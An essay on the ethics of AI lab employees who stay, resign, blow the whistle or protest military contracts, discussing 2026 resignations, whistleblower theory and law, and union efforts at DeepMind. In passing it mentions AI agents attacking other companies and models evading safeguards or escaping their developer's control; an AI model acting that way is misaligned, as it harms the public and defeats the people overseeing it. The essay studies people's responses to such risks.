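A researcher who stays to influence the work should give someone outside the company a dated copy of her conditions for leaving. If a condition is met and she still wants to stay, she would have to tell that person which new fact justifies it. Bethe would have had to give such a justification in 1951, when his hope of proving the hydrogen bomb impossible had failed. Anyone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause would have had to give one in February 2026.

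Written conditions can also give Ruth more influence. She should tell her manager about the first and last, because a threat to leave can change a decision only if the people making it know about the threat.

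## Resigning and warning the public

If one of Ruth's conditions for leaving is met, she has to decide how much to tell people. She could leave without explanation, say publicly why she left, or also reveal facts the company wants to keep secret, such as the results of a failed safety test. Leaving needs little justification, because nobody owes a company their labour indefinitely. Explaining her decision is ordinary speech, unless she has signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Disclosing confidential facts breaks a promise to her employer and can be dangerous, since details of how a model evades its safeguards could help criminals as well as regulators.

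Some people announce their resignation without saying why they are leaving. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned in February 2026 that "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) reported that he referred to the company only vaguely in his letter and gave no reason for leaving. Readers didn't learn what he wanted Anthropic to do differently. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he wasn't its head of safety.

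### When an insider has to speak

The philosopher Richard De George gave the standard account of whistleblowing in his textbook *Business Ethics*, first published in 1982. He thought employees owe their employer some loyalty, and that they may blow the whistle only under three conditions:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to an immediate superior.
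3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has tried the other internal routes, up to the board if necessary.

Whistleblowing becomes a duty if two more conditions hold:

4. The employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial person of the danger.
5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

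Michael Davis, another philosopher, objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this account ties the duty to preventing harm, which whistleblowers rarely do. His own theory bases the duty on complicity. Under his theory, employees must reveal what they have learned through their work if they joined the organisation voluntarily and believe, correctly and with justification, that it is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak out.

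The theories differ on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch in January 1986, he and his colleagues warned that rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Boisjoly then embarrassed his employer by giving testimony and documents to the presidential commission investigating the accident. Davis argued that De George's conditions can't explain this as whistleblowing, because the harm had already happened. On Davis's own theory, Boisjoly had to speak because his silence would have made him part of a misleading account of the disaster. A defender of De George could reply that an honest inquiry would help prevent the next accident, but Boisjoly would surely have owed the commission the truth even if the shuttle program had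 ended.

De George and Davis also disagree about employees who have no part in the wrong. Suppose the cook at Ruth's company finds a report showing that managers hid a failed safety test. The cook complains all the way up to the board without success, and knows that a regulator would act on the report. De George would require the cook to disclose it. Davis's theory would not, because the cook's work contributes almost nothing to the wrong, although the cook might still have an ordinary duty to help people in danger.

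If Ruth had the same report but expected disclosure to change nothing, De George would permit her to disclose it, while Davis would require her to because her pretraining work would otherwise contribute to the next reckless run.

Davis is right that the people who built a model owe the public more than someone who merely heard about it. But his theory applies only when someone has done wrong, and a company that took every reasonable care could still build something it couldn't control. De George's demand for documents makes sense when the facts are confidential, because outsiders can't otherwise tell a warning from a grudge. His demand for a good chance of success is harder to accept. If hundreds of employees are worried but each expects their own warning to achieve little, then by his standard none of them has a duty to speak, even though they might achieve a lot together.

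### Who left in 2026, and why

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He had moved there from OpenAI because he considered Anthropic more cautious, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). In posts on X, which Revkin reprinted, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He said a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might be necessary to prevent a global race. He also wrote that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press "express fear privately". That remark was the closest he came to revealing a confidence, and he published no documents.

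Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as talking up the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make companies skip steps in future.

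News reports called Coxon a whistleblower, but he would hardly meet De George's conditions for a duty to blow the whistle. He offered no evidence of hidden wrongdoing, and he objected mainly to a strategy that the companies pursue openly. He didn't need to meet those conditions to speak out, because anyone may criticise a former employer's public strategy.

On 11 September, Joe Benton explained why he had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier. He argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and thought Anthropic had been partly lucky to avoid an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. He went to METR because a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wanted to show that independent checks are possible, and called for companies to report near misses as well as accidents. Josh Engels also moved to METR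 in 2026, from Google.

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarises his argument that OpenAI guarantees periodic failures by releasing systems and improving the safeguards when problems appear. Robinson said those failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making either safe.

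Robinson considered whether he should have stayed and fought for changes to staffing and culture, but wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to think about big changes. He concluded that much of the pressure for safety has to come from outside. His experience supports 80,000 Hours' advice against taking a job mainly to change a company's culture, although one person's account can't show what a more determined or better-placed colleague could have done.

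These resignations concerned the danger of losing control of AI. Caitlin Kalinowski had left OpenAI's robotics team in March over the company's deal with the Pentagon, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported.

### How the companies replied

OpenAI said in response to Robinson that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was strengthening the security of its research and testing environments, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. These measures are relevant, but they don't address his complaint that the company lacked people who knew how to run a dangerous operation safely.

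*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic officially responded to Coxon by saying it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Five days after Coxon resigned, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." As paddo points out, Amodei agreed about the danger but not the remedy, because the slowdown he proposed did not include a temporary ban.

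### Bengio's appeal and the people who stayed

On 8 October Bengio addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He said he wasn't judging those who stay at frontier companies, and that they have "real reasons to continue". The main one is that employees have far more information and resources than the public, which they can use to do good. He asked them to consider honestly whether they wanted to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink. But he told anyone who truly puts safety first that it was time to leave.

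Bengio's reason was that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quoted Coxon's description of former colleagues who accept the race as inevitable, keep their heads down and try to make their own work as safe as possible. He also suggested an alternative employer, LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025 that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in the month he wrote. Offering an alternative makes his appeal more practical, because researchers could leave their companies without leaving the field, but it also means he was recruiting for his own organization.

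Some senior staff had already explained their position in September, in reply to Coxon. Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, and he considered the danger from current models low. Samuel Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. This explains why the companies continue, but it doesn't show that his colleagues are right to help them.

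A better defence of staying is that both men made Coxon's warning more credible. People expect someone who has resigned to be critical, whereas Hubinger confirmed the criticism while still working at Anthropic. Bengio could reply that Hubinger would have known just as much the day after he left. That is true, but models improve so quickly that a former employee's knowledge is soon out of date.

Hirschman's point that exit can weaken voice also counts against the appeal, if only the most careful researchers follow it. The appeal makes most sense for someone in Ruth's position, because pretraining work speeds up the race and she can do useful work elsewhere. For a safety researcher, whether to follow it depends on how much an independent organisation could find out. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, so an outside evaluator can sometimes learn more about an incident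 than most employees do, although it depends on the companies for access.

### Agreements not to criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and anyone who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, refused to sign when he left in April 2024, although he said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. The news site Vox revealed the terms the following month. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them, and OpenAI dropped them and released most former staff from their promises. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past agreements had included such promises, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people with safety concerns.

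An agreement never to criticise a company does more damage than an ordinary confidentiality clause. The company has good reasons to protect its training methods, but this agreement also covers opinions and facts that are already public. If employees can't even mention the agreement, outsiders may take their silence for approval.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to do four things:

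- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- let staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The final request resembles De George's rule that employees should try internal routes first. The signatories explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared involved no illegal act.

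### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees who report a serious danger even if the company hasn't broken any law. The European Union's general whistleblower rules cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. American federal protection comes mostly from laws written for other purposes.

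| | California's SB 53 | US federal law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Depends on the law | Staff, contractors, job applicants and former staff |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Mainly breaches of existing laws, such as securities fraud | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
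| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can act | Mainly government agencies, and sometimes managers | The company, the authorities and in some cases the public |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes risks from a model that escapes its developer's control. Large developers must give covered staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and must give those who use it monthly updates on any investigation.

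SB 53 would probably not protect Ruth. A pretraining researcher's job is to make models stronger, so she may not count as someone responsible for managing safety risks, even if she is the first to notice that a training run is going wrong. It also does not protect anyone for posting on social media or talking to a journalist.

European law gives more protection to employees who go public. It covers them if the company and the authorities have failed to act, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Allowing for urgent danger is a sensible addition to De George's conditions, because a training run could finish before a complaint reached the board. But these protections apply through the national laws of EU countries, so they may not help a researcher who works in San Francisco.

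Federal securities rules forbid companies to stop staff from reporting violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee could rely on these rules if a company misled investors about safety, but not simply because a model was dangerous. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect people who report AI dangers to public safety. In the summer of 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, it would turn much of the framework in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into federal law, including reports on incidents and on models that companies use internally.

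### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The gaps in these laws matter for staff who work with outside evaluators. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the reason he was given concerned how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

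The three responded on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, including its Safety and Security Committee. They warned that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They also urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

Nobody can judge the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI may be right that they broke its rules, and a company that gives evaluators access needs its staff to respect the limits it has agreed with them. But METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, so SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to it. If employees think that one wrong message to an evaluator could end their careers, they will answer its questions more cautiously and the evaluator will learn less. The company could reduce this problem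 by agreeing with the evaluator on written rules for what staff may share, and by letting the evaluator take part in any investigation of an alleged breach.

### What the resignations changed

The resignations brought the danger to public attention. According to paddo, Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI over safety and about 1 million for Sharma's. These figures count views rather than people, and not everyone who joined the discussion was persuaded. Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI.

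paddo attributes the difference in views to the serving employees who confirmed what Coxon said. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The summer's attacks had already worried people, and Coxon's accusation was much clearer than Sharma's. The Wall Street Journal also published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, which suggests that he had planned the announcement with the press. No one can say how much each of these contributed.

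The effect on governments is less clear. Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's posts "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to pause AI development, but he had started before the resignation. AI executives met President Trump around the time Robinson's essay appeared and signed a non-binding pledge to add safety controls. The resignations may have helped bring that about, but so may the agents' attacks on other companies. Bengio says the UN Security Council called him to brief it on those attacks.

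Several of the companies' safety measures can't have been a response to Coxon, because they came first. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some evaluations during the summer, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). On 19 August, Albergotti discussed OpenAI's slowdown of its frontier work in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (2026). Nine days later, according to Nolan, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, so the slowdown was limited.

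Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned, and raised two of the same concerns. But rival chief executives backed it at almost the same time, which would have been hard to arrange in four days. Coxon may have affected the call's timing or reception more than its content. Coxon is more likely to have influenced Anthropic's later decision to delay a pretraining run, though the companies' own security incidents could also explain it. Internal plans from before 8 September would help settle this, as would a statement from the managers about what changed their minds.

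The best-supported effect of Coxon's resignation is on other researchers. Benton had already left, but he wrote that Coxon's resignation made him want to explain his reasons sooner than he had planned. Hubinger and Marks posted their statements in reply to Coxon, and Bengio quoted him when asking others to leave. Coxon could hardly have known beforehand that senior colleagues would support him in public, which is a good reason not to make the duty to speak depend on whether speaking is likely to succeed. About three weeks after Coxon resigned, news of the dismissals at OpenAI gave researchers there a reason to keep quiet.

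## Staff protests against military contracts

Employees who object to their company's work are safer and more powerful when they act together. OpenAI could dismiss three safety researchers and carry on, but dismissing three hundred would have crippled it. Staff at AI companies have acted together most often over military contracts. Google's employees forced the company out of a Pentagon project in 2018 but failed to keep it out of a much broader one in 2026.

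### Refusing together

A company can usually replace one person who refuses, but it runs out of replacements if enough colleagues refuse too. Suppose ten specialists run a project that has to stop if three of them refuse. One person's refusal makes the difference only if exactly two of the other nine also refuse. If each of the nine has a 5 percent chance of refusing, this happens about 6 percent of the time. If each has a 20 percent chance, it happens about 30 percent of the time. At 50 percent the figure falls to about 7 percent, because the project will probably stop whatever one person does. An extra refusal is still useful then, since managers find it harder to punish a larger group.

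Each person also needs some assurance that the others will join. Someone who refuses alone loses their job and changes nothing, so a team can keep working on a project that most of its members would give up. One remedy is a conditional pledge, which takes effect only when a set number of people have signed. A trusted outsider can keep the names secret until then.

Alex Turner, who campaigned inside Google DeepMind in 2026, thought the company could still break up such a group by offering a few senior members large bonuses to stay, because the others would no longer know who was committed. A pledge is therefore safer if it requires more signatures than the refusal needs to succeed.

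In 1985, the year David Parnas resigned from the missile-defence panel, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge neither to seek nor to accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the professors in the twenty leading US physics departments, so a physicist in one of those departments could sign without standing out.

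The programme continued despite the pledge, and thousands of other scientists applied for the money. But officials could no longer suggest that the leading physicists supported them, and Congress repeatedly gave the programme less than President Reagan asked for, though worries about the budget may explain that as well as the pledge does. Signing was easier for the physicists than it would be for most AI researchers, because the physicists could keep their jobs and look for money elsewhere.

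### Google leaves Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from drones, partly to help choose targets. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons designed mainly to injure people, or for surveillance that broke international norms. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

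According to Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until he became its chair in August 2026, its founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that nobody would use its technology for "military or intelligence purposes". In 2018 DeepMind also pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

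How much the Maven protest achieved depends on what the protesters wanted. It kept Google's engineers out of the project and won a written rule that lasted nearly seven years. It did not stop the use of AI in drone warfare, because the Pentagon found other contractors, including Palantir.

Microsoft instead stayed in the bidding for the cloud contract and relied on its offer to move objectors to other projects. A few months later, some of its staff protested against a $479 million contract to adapt the company's HoloLens headset for soldiers. They pointed out that the offer did nothing for engineers who had built the headset for architects and other civilian users before the army became a customer. A transfer lets people avoid future work on a project but doesn't remove what they have already contributed. This problem is worse for general-purpose AI models, because customers can put them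 to new uses after training.

### Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. The contract barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular parts of the government, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. Training documents leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli ministries, including the defence ministry, could use Google's tools for detecting faces and tracking objects.

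In April 2024, employees opposed to Nimbus held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and California. The police arrested nine people, and Google dismissed about 50 employees in the following days, according to the campaign group that organised the protest. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in the disruption, while the group said some were bystanders. Few employers would tolerate staff occupying an executive's office, which is very different from declining to work on a project. But dismissing so many people also gave employees who had only signed petitions a reason to worry.

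Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement but later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the two statements can't both be true. The revised principles called for human oversight and respect for international law, but the company no longer named any military use it would always refuse, so employees lost the clearest rule they could hold it to.

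### The Pentagon's terms

A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic's existing contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave the company until 27 February 2026 to drop these limits.

Anthropic refused. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the Pentagon then told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the label in court, and a federal judge later described it as illegal retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic's leaders made the decision to refuse, so it isn't an example of staff overruling management, but it showed that a frontier AI company could turn the Pentagon down and that doing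 so could do the company serious harm.

OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said the terms protected the same limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes. Employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

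Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against mass surveillance of Americans. He warned that OpenAI had published only part of the contract and that the rest might weaken this guarantee. The staff protest therefore seems to have achieved something, though OpenAI was also under pressure from losing customers.

In late April, when news leaked that Google was close to a similar deal, about 600 employees signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Google signed the deal anyway. On 1 May the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) named Google among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

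Google's agreement includes wording that its AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Bullock added that if a safeguard in the model stopped the government from doing something lawful, Google would have to remove it. Google has said it checks public-sector contracts against its policies and principles and gives employees ways to raise concerns. Such checks can do little about uses Google doesn't know about, and it may learn of very few of the uses on a classified network.

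### Turner, Mayrhofer and Liguori

Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. He doubted that management would care if a hundred ordinary engineers left, so he looked for one person the company could not do without. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. At Turner's urging, Dean signed a brief to the court in support of Anthropic. Turner also wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. Hassabis passed them to senior policy staff, who never answered Turner.

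The campaign had some effect on the Pentagon's side of the negotiations. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and that the researchers' signatures on the brief added to their doubts. But Google signed six weeks later, and Turner left on 9 June.

Turner argues that people who signed the 2018 pledge had three honest options: explain how staying was consistent with it, admit that they no longer held it, or quit. He is right that they owed an explanation, because they had publicly promised not to support autonomous weapons and their company had given up its power to prevent that use. A signer could reply that supplying a general-purpose model is not the same as supporting a weapon, though this defence will weaken as models improve. One DeepMind researcher who criticised the deal told Nolan that today's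 language models are too large and slow to run on a drone.

Turner's guess that Dean never privately threatened to leave is less convincing. He reasons that a threat would have produced some binding limits in the agreement, but the Pentagon was demanding the same broad terms from every company, so a threat could have failed. Dean left Google that summer, but no public evidence connects his departure with the agreement.

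René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, Google's phone software, also resigned. His letter to colleagues was titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass". Collins, in a piece with the same title, reports that Mayrhofer objected to Google quietly dropping its carbon-neutral goals but considered the Pentagon agreement worse. He argued that the current US government had repeatedly treated violations of international law as lawful. If he was right, limiting the military to "any lawful purpose" offered little protection.

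Sofia Liguori worked at DeepMind on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She knew nothing about Nimbus when she joined in 2023, and learned about its role in Gaza while on maternity leave. After returning in August 2025, she wrote to her team, asked to discuss Nimbus at a meeting and posted news articles about it in internal channels. A senior manager turned down the discussion. Liguori told Breese that moderators deleted posts containing the word "genocide" on the grounds of aggressive language. When Google signed the Pentagon agreement, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday, and she officially resigned on 20 October 2026.

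Unlike the pretraining lead at a reckless company, Liguori did work that most people would be glad to see done. She came to describe it as "building the nice face of the devil" because she thought it made the rest of the company's business look respectable. The Catholic moral theologians who warned about scandal had the same worry. It is a stronger reason to speak up about the rest of the business, as she did, than to give up work on power grids, which is valuable whoever pays for it.

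DeepMind's employment contracts contained a promise never to criticise the company, and she broke it by publishing the terms. The one clear result of her departure came in early November, when a Google executive told the company's UK staff that it would not enforce the promise against people who criticised it after leaving. Google could give up this rule much more easily than the military contracts she was protesting against.

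Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, had resigned earlier in October, saying Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified work. The BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but did not say how many. These departures were spread over about five months. If the same people had given notice together in April, before Google signed, management would have had to consider all the resignations at once.

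### A union at DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff have tried to solve this problem by forming a union. In a May 2026 vote, 98 percent of Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind supported asking the company to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) notes that only union members took part, so the result did not show what other staff wanted. The members wanted Google to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model.

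Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through ACAS, a public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the two sides had 20 working days to negotiate and could extend this period. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition.

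The unions applied for a ballot in November. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google also let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices in the same month, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that the staff would vote soon. If more people vote for the union than against it, it will negotiate for about 1,200 employees.

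A secret ballot gives workers much of the assurance that a lone objector lacks, because nobody has to go first and the result shows how much support there is. A union can also set a date for its members to strike together. Liguori thinks the companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and Steinhorn reports that the company worries so much about losing them that it hasn't laid anyone off in years.

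Even if the unions win the vote, Google may not have to discuss weapons. When it turned down voluntary recognition, it said the unions had asked to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). It now argues that staff can't negotiate over which contracts they work on. British law mostly supports Google, because compulsory recognition covers only those three subjects unless the employer agrees to more.

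British law protects strikes only when they are mainly about matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work, and a strike over Google's choice of customers could look political. The union's best way around this may be to demand a right to refuse projects, because whether an employee has to work on a targeting system is a question about that employee's duties. Managers could also grant this right without cancelling the Pentagon contract. It would affect the contract only if too few employees were willing to do the work.

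### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

The two protests at Google began in much the same way but took place under very different conditions.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Pentagon agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Google supplied | AI for analysing drone video | Gemini, for any lawful government purpose |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 600 at first, later perhaps 1,000 |
| Known resignations | Around a dozen | A handful |
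| Other companies | Some took military work | Seven others made agreements |
| Response to a company that refused | Criticism from officials | Action against Anthropic's business |
| Outcome | Google let the contract lapse | Google kept the agreement |

The second protest was much smaller. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 by late 2025, so the share who signed fell from nearly 5 percent to around half a percent, even using the higher count of signatures. This comparison slightly understates the second protest, because many of the signers worked at DeepMind, whose staff mattered more to the product in dispute.

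Controls on internal discussion probably explain much of the fall in numbers. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google also never announced the 2026 agreement to its staff. Turner learned about it from a group chat, and a colleague said that many employees still hadn't heard of the deal or the letter. Staff also had less time to organise in 2026, because Google signed within days of the leak. In 2018 they had months, because the contract they opposed was already under way and would come up for renewal.

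Employees also blame layoffs. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and employees who expect more cuts have good reason to keep quiet. But layoffs can't explain much about DeepMind, where researchers had little fear of losing their jobs and still could not change the decision.

Similarly, one DeepMind researcher thought automation had already made protest harder, but it is more likely to do so in future, because DeepMind still struggles to replace its best people. Some of the union's supporters want to win recognition now, before the company can claim that software will do their jobs.

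It was easier for Google to sign because its rivals had signed. The Pentagon could have used models from OpenAI or xAI if Google had refused, and Google's managers could tell staff that the company was only doing what the rest of the industry did. Turner argues that a refusal by Google, after Anthropic's, might have encouraged other companies to resist. That was plausible in February, when Anthropic was waiting to see who would support it, but less plausible by late April, after OpenAI and xAI had accepted the terms.

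The most obvious difference from Maven is government pressure. The Pentagon had just punished Anthropic, and Google had far more to lose from such treatment than from letting Maven lapse. But pressure in 2026 can't explain why Google removed its promise on weapons a year earlier or dismissed the Nimbus protesters in 2024. By then its leaders had decided that they wanted military and government work. After the agreement, they told staff that Google "proudly" works with the US military.

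This suggests that the Maven protest succeeded partly because managers cared little about losing the contract. Maven was a small part of Google's business, and the staff made it more trouble than it was worth. By 2026 Google's leaders wanted the work, their rivals had accepted it and the government was ready to punish a refusal. A protest as large as the one in 2018 would probably have failed too, unless it had included people whose departure would have set back Gemini.

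### The objection from democratic authority

Some people think that staff should lose these disputes. In 2019 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered the HoloLens protest by saying that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies elect to protect their freedoms. The argument behind this runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, voters choose the government, and the law limits what it may do.
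2. Decisions about defence affect everyone, so elected officials should make them.
3. Engineers who withhold a technology from the armed forces are making such a decision for everyone else.
4. Engineers should therefore supply the technology for any lawful use, and press for better laws as citizens.

This argument has considerable merit. Nobody elected Google's engineers, who are richer than most citizens and differ from them in other ways. People who welcome the engineers' refusal to help a government they dislike might object if engineers with the opposite politics refused to help one they support.

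The usual reply is that refusing to do something yourself isn't the same as forbidding it. After Google left Maven, the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, so the employees had not taken any decision away from elected officials. But this reply is weaker when a protest can stop a project. If only a few companies can build a technology and their best researchers all refuse, the government can't get it, and the refusal amounts to a veto. Turner wanted Dean's threat to have that kind of power, at least over Google. Protesters can't claim both that their refusal will stop a project and that it leaves the government free to go ahead.

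Even an effective refusal leaves a democratic government with other options. It can accept limits in the contract, pay other people to build the system, or ask the legislature to require companies to supply it. The last option would force politicians to defend the policy in public. Anthropic also didn't stop the Pentagon from buying other companies' models. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can refuse to buy without trying to damage the supplier's other business.

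The first premise has a different weakness, because something can be lawful without voters or legislators having chosen it. American agencies can buy people's personal data from commercial brokers. Legal experts told Nolan that an AI system could combine such data into something close to mass surveillance without breaking current law, although several statutes seem designed to prevent it. Congress wrote those statutes before such systems existed. Voters also can't judge how a government uses AI on a classified network if they never find out about it.

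The second premise leaves out people who can't vote for the government in question. Palestinians in Gaza can't vote in American or Israeli elections, so neither government has a democratic mandate from them. This doesn't make every foreign military operation wrong, but an engineer can't defend one just by pointing to an election.

The objection is strongest against employees who take a military job and then interfere with it. An engineer who secretly disables a system that soldiers are relying on during an operation may get them killed, and has made a decision that belonged to their commanders. This risk gives staff another reason to give notice early. The objection is weakest against someone who only declines the work. The United States excused pacifists from fighting even when it conscripted soldiers for Vietnam. A state that makes such allowances for draftees can hardly demand that civilian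 engineers help with every lawful use of force.

Staff need more support to claim control over the company's contracts than to claim a personal right of refusal, because control affects colleagues who disagree. But Google's executives weren't elected either, and they made the agreement without asking anyone. The independent ethics body the union wants would at least make them explain such decisions.

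### From a military use to the model itself

Liguori first objected to a cloud contract with one government, but by the time she resigned, she objected to the technology itself. As Biddle reported, she acknowledged in her letter that AI might help people in a "fantasy world", but said that racing to deploy AI agents in today's world would be "a net evil".

Her reasoning applies better to general-purpose models than to most technology. The engineers on Maven could have gone on improving Google's search engine without helping anyone analyse drone footage. Gemini's engineers can't separate their work this way, because the same model writes emails and supports military planning. When they make it better at reasoning, the Pentagon gets that improvement too. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the things he had worked to improve "might be used in very different ways".

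A protest against a use therefore also applies to work on the capability for as long as the developer has given up its power to prevent that use. If Google won a binding ban on autonomous weapons, checked by outside auditors, someone who objected only to those weapons could return to work on Gemini. Ruth could not take the pretraining job on that basis, because she fears that a model may escape human control, which a better contract with the Pentagon would not prevent.

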